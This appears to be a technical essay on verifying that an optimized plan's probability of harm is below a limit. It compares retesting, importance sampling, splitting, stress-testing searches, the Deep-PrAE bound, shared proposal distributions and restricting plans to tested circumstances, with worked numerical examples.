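A test that allows no harmful runs also rejects many acceptable plans. A plan with half the permitted harm passes only 22% of the time, and a plan with a tenth of it passes 74%. Designers can allow one harmful run if they increase the number of runs to about 474,000. The plan with a tenth of the permitted harm then passes 92% of the time.

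Retesting weakens the guarantee. Suppose the designers send each rejected plan back to the optimizer and test its replacement with new runs. A plan just over the limit has a 5% chance of passing, so if ten such plans are tested, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the designers would have to require about 530,000 harmless runs per attempt. This problem only affects plans near the limit, because plan B would almost certainly cause harm at least once in 300,000 runs.

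The number of harmless runs the test needs depends mostly on the limit. Barrera and colleagues cite tolerated probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ for structural failures and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic events in aviation. At one simulation per second, the test would take about eight hours for the structural limit and 95 years for the aviation limit.

### A second estimate with a different design

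When plain runs would take too long, designers can estimate the harm again with a proposal or score based on different assumptions. Because splitting is unbiased for practically any score, Bréhier and colleagues advise repeating the estimate with several scores, and with different numbers of runs and discards, until the confidence intervals overlap.

The same check works for importance sampling. If the designers reassess plan B with 10,000 draws from N(−4,1), the estimate is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ with an apparent error of 2%. The first estimate was 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ with an apparent error of 3%, so at least one error bar must be wrong.

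When estimates conflict like this, the higher one deserves more trust. By Markov's inequality, the chance that an unbiased, non-negative estimate is t or more times the true value is at most 1/t. The second estimate is 23 times the limit δ, so a plan within the limit would produce an estimate this high at most about 4% of the time, or 9% if we account for the designers making two estimates. This bound holds for any proposal and does not depend on the error bar. No similar rule limits how often an estimate is far too low, so a low estimate cannot justify approving a plan in the way that a high one can justify rejecting it.

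Agreement between two estimates is weaker evidence than disagreement because both proposals may neglect the same region. Suppose the circumstances include a second independent number, y, and the plan also causes harm when y exceeds 4, which has probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. If both proposals shift only x, 20,000 draws contain no such failure 53% of the time. When one does occur, its weight is usually so small that it hardly changes the estimate.

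The optimization also must not use the second design. If the optimizer must satisfy both estimates, it can still choose a plan whose harm falls in regions that both designs miss.

### Searching for failures and optimizing again

Designers can also search for circumstances in which the chosen plan fails. Adaptive stress testing, for example, uses a learning algorithm to steer a simulation towards likely failures. Arief and colleagues consider such searches easier to apply than formal verification but lacking in rigour. Designers can use the results of a search to decide where to put the next component of their proposal, although the search does not estimate a probability.

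The designers could therefore search for the most likely failure of each plan the optimizer returns, and add a component there if the current proposal distribution neglects it. They would then estimate the harm again. If the estimate now exceeds the limit, the optimizer would look for another plan using the improved estimate.

The designers need to keep the proposal's old components. If they respond to plan B by replacing N(4,1) with N(−3.5,1), the new proposal covers the low side but neglects the high side. The optimizer can then return a plan whose harm falls above 3.5, and the loop may alternate between the two sides indefinitely.

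Keeping the components prevents this, but each round can still produce a plan whose harm falls in another missed region. Adding a component makes the estimate count harm in one region, but harm in the remaining missed regions still goes uncounted. Suppose the circumstances consist of ten independent numbers and a plan can fail when any of them is very high or very low. There are then 20 possible failure regions. If the designers begin with one component and each search finds one new region, they may need 19 more rounds before the estimate covers them all.

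The loop is sure to end if plans can fail only in a fixed list of ways, because the designers eventually have a component for each. Software usually has no such list. The designers can also stop if an exact search proves that every failure within a distance ρ of the centre belongs to a region they have covered. When p is a standard normal distribution, all other failures together then have a probability of at most

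P(|x| > ρ).

To bring this below 10⁻⁵, the search must cover everything within 4.42 standard deviations when x is a single number, and within 7.1 when x consists of 15 numbers. A local search that finds no harm doesn't prove that the whole region is free of it, so the designers still need plain runs at the end, with the number of attempts fixed in advance.

### Deep-PrAE

Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE), a method by Arief and colleagues, estimates an upper bound on the probability of harm. It treats circumstances as harmful unless a safe run implies that they are safe.

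Its central assumption is orthogonal monotonicity. Measure every circumstance as a distance from its normal value. If a plan causes harm at some point x, it must also cause harm at every point that is at least as extreme as x in all coordinates. It follows that one safe run at x rules out harm in the whole box between the origin and x. The method has these steps:

1. Run the simulator on an initial sample and label each point harmful or safe. The sample can come from any method, including cross-entropy or splitting.
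2. Draw the box between the origin and each safe point. Under the assumption, the plan is safe throughout these boxes, so the area outside them contains the entire failure region.
3. Train a neural network to separate harmful points from safe ones. Adjust its threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the boxes. The rest is the outer set, which also contains the entire failure region.
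4. Find the dominating points of the outer set one at a time, with the same kind of search that Bai and colleagues used for the digit classifier.
5. Sample from a mixture with an equal share for each dominating point, and estimate the probability of the outer set.

The designers could skip the network and use the area outside the boxes directly, but its jagged boundary has many corners, and each can become a dominating point. The network gives a smoother boundary. If the network consists of simple piecewise-linear units, the search in step 4 is again exact. The last step doesn't need the simulator, because the network classifies each draw as inside or outside the outer set.

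Arief and colleagues proved that the resulting estimate is unlikely to fall below the true probability μ by more than a chosen fraction, and that the number of runs needed grows only polynomially in log(1/μ). If the network is poor, the bound is looser but still valid.

Plan B shows how this method differs from ordinary importance sampling. Arief and colleagues note that the method extends to failures on both sides of the origin if boxes are drawn separately on each side. Suppose the initial sample is 10,000 draws from N(4,1). In 73% of studies no draw is negative, so the negative side has no box and the method counts every negative value as harmful. The upper bound is then about 0.5, and the acceptance rule rejects the plan. If the plan were safe at −4.5, a single run there would reduce the lower side's contribution to 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. Plan B has no safe run below −3.5, so its bound cannot fall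 below 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, apart from sampling error.

One run can replace so much testing only because of the monotonicity assumption. If a larger disturbance can be safer than a smaller one, the bound may be far too low. A controller might detect a large sensor error and switch to a backup, but miss a moderate error. Suppose a plan causes harm only when x is between −2.01 and −2, which has a probability of 5.3 × 10⁻⁴. A safe run at −4.5 would wrongly clear this band, although the harm is more than 50 times the limit. An optimizer working against the bound would face no penalty for choosing such plans. Plain runs are a good complement, since 13,000 of them would reveal this failure 99.9% of the time.

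Arief and colleagues first tested Deep-PrAE on a two-dimensional problem with two dominating points and probabilities that reached 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ or lower. A cross-entropy proposal with a single normal distribution found only one of the points. Its estimates were about 50% too low, though their computed relative error was mostly below 5%. Splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. Deep-PrAE started with the samples from the faulty cross-entropy proposal, and its upper and lower bounds still contained the true value every time. The upper bound from the boxes alone was up to a hundred times looser than the network's, and in one case the boxes gave 64 dominating points where the network gave two.

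In the driving experiment, an automated car follows a human-driven car for 60 seconds, using the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for keeping a safe distance. The random circumstances are 15 changes in the leading car's acceleration, one every four seconds. A crash occurs if the gap between the cars becomes negative. Each method used 10,000 samples, and plain simulation produced no crash in any setting.

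In one setting, Deep-PrAE had 42 dominating points, compared with 5,644 for the boxes alone, and it found them in about a quarter of the time. Arief and colleagues calculated that 1,000 runs, or about 400 seconds of computing, would be enough to assess whether the crash probability was below 10⁻⁸, compared with 3.7 months for plain simulation. The bound's relative error would be about 1%. If this means the variance divided by the squared mean, as it does elsewhere in the paper, the standard error would be about 10% of the bound.

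The single-distribution cross-entropy method and splitting again gave stable estimates, but these were lower than the estimates from more flexible proposals, so both methods probably missed some crashes. Nobody knew the true crash probability, so the experiment could not confirm that the upper bound was above it. Arief and colleagues describe the driving problem as close to monotone, so their guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

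The bounds were also fairly wide. Arief and colleagues give figures of 10⁻² for Deep-PrAE and 10⁻⁶ for the boxes, which appear to be the lower bound divided by the upper bound. If so, a plan checked with Deep-PrAE might need to be up to 100 times safer than the limit to pass. Each new plan needs its own labelled runs, because a safe run of one plan does not show that another is safe.

### One proposal for every plan

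Barrera and colleagues take a different approach, which is to find a single proposal that works for every plan the optimizer might consider. They require that, for some ε below 1, the variance for every plan is at most ε times the variance of plain simulation. A sufficient condition is that no harmful draw has a weight above ε under any plan. As with a defensive mixture, this limit on the weights also limits the variance:

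variance of one run ≤ ε · μ(π) − μ(π)² ≤ ε · μ(π) · (1 − μ(π)).

The condition rules out missed regions, but its usefulness depends on how much the failure regions of different plans overlap. Let U be the set of circumstances in which at least one candidate plan causes harm. The condition requires q(x) to be at least p(x)/ε throughout U. Since q's total probability is one, ε must be at least the probability of U under p.

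Suppose every candidate is known to be safe between −3.5 and 3.5. The designers can sample from p restricted to values outside this range, which gives every draw a weight of 4.7 × 10⁻⁴. For any plan with a harm probability of 10⁻⁵, they then need about 4,600 runs to reach a relative error of 10%, no matter where outside the range the plan fails. Plain simulation would need about 10 million. But if the candidates include programs that could fail in any circumstances, U has probability one, and no common proposal can meet the condition with ε below 1.

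Barrera and colleagues partly avoid this limit by letting the weight depend on the plan. They route connections through a communications network in which each connection is active or inactive at random. A link fails to carry its traffic if too many connections routed through it are active at once. Connections that use other links don't affect whether this link fails, so the weight can leave them out. The estimate remains unbiased and its variance cannot increase.

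In the earlier example of a wide proposal, 20 irrelevant dimensions made the estimate unreliable, and leaving them out of the weight would fix the problem. But the designers would have to know which dimensions are irrelevant for each plan, which is obvious from a routing table but seldom from a complex program. The method also assumes that all components of the circumstances are independent, an assumption Tong and colleagues consider restrictive.

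The proposal has to work for plans that violate the limit, but it does not need to cover every conceivable plan. Barrera and colleagues warn that reducing the variance for plans far outside the limit is counterproductive. An estimate under N(4,1) could easily make Plan B look acceptable, even though its harm is 23 times the limit, so a list of relevant violations should not depend on the old estimate.

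Glasserman and Juneja (2008), in *Uniformly Efficient Importance Sampling for the Tail Distribution*, worked out how many components such a proposal needs in a simple case. The event is that the average of n random steps exceeds a, and the same samples must serve for every a in an interval. If the proposal is the tilt to t, the relative variance at threshold a grows like e^(n·P), where

P = I(a) − I(t) − I′(t) · (a − t).

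This penalty is the vertical distance between the rate function and its tangent at t. It is zero only at a = t, so no single tilt is efficient for two thresholds.

For standard normal steps the penalty is (a − t)²/2. If a ranges from 1 to 2, the best single tilt is 1.5, and the penalty at either end is 1/8. With n = 100, that penalty multiplies the relative variance by about e^(12.5), or 270,000. Five evenly spaced tilts reduce this factor to about 1.6, but dividing the draws among them can multiply the relative variance by up to five. Glasserman and Juneja proved that a mixture of tilts is efficient for the whole interval if the number of tilts grows fast enough with n, or if the mixture contains a continuous range of tilts.

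Covering plans that differ only in a threshold is therefore fairly easy. But the plans in their problem all fail in the same direction, and a mixture of tilts between 1 and 2 would still neglect failures below zero. When the circumstances have many dimensions, covering every direction probably requires exponentially many components.

### Restricting plans to tested circumstances

Instead of extending the tests to every circumstance, designers can require the plan to stop where the tests end. Let T be the set of circumstances in which they have tested the plan well enough to measure its harm. Then

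μ(π) ≤ probability of harm within T + probability that the plan operates outside T.

An acceptance rule based on this bound counts all untested operation as harm, so the optimizer gains nothing by moving failures into untested conditions. The rule resembles the eligible-actions constraint for logged decisions, except that it limits when a plan may operate rather than which actions it may take. Carmakers similarly define an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds and weather in which an automated car may drive itself.

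How much usefulness the plan loses depends on how much the tests cover. If the designers allow plan B to operate only above about 0.2, where 10,000 draws from N(4,1) usually reach, it must stop in 58% of circumstances. If they have also tested the range from −3 to 0.2 thoroughly, it needs to stop only below −3, or about once in 740 journeys. Its probability of harm falls from 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, provided that the system recognizes these circumstances in time and can stop safely, as a car often can by pulling over but an aircraft in flight cannot.

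The plan also stops more often when it has to monitor more quantities. If it stops whenever any of ten independent normal quantities is more than three standard deviations from its mean, it stops 2.7% of the time. With 100 such quantities, it stops 24% of the time.

A stricter policy is to accept only plans that cannot cause harm in any circumstances. This needs no probability estimate, and Barrera and colleagues calculated how much capacity it requires in small ring networks. With nine nodes, a design that never runs out of capacity needs 180 units. Allowing each link a one-in-a-million chance of running out reduces this to 117. With seven nodes, the figures are 84 and 68. The designs that allow this risk also use different routes. If a planner keeps the routes of the nine-node design that never runs out and only removes unnecessary capacity, the network still needs 126 units.
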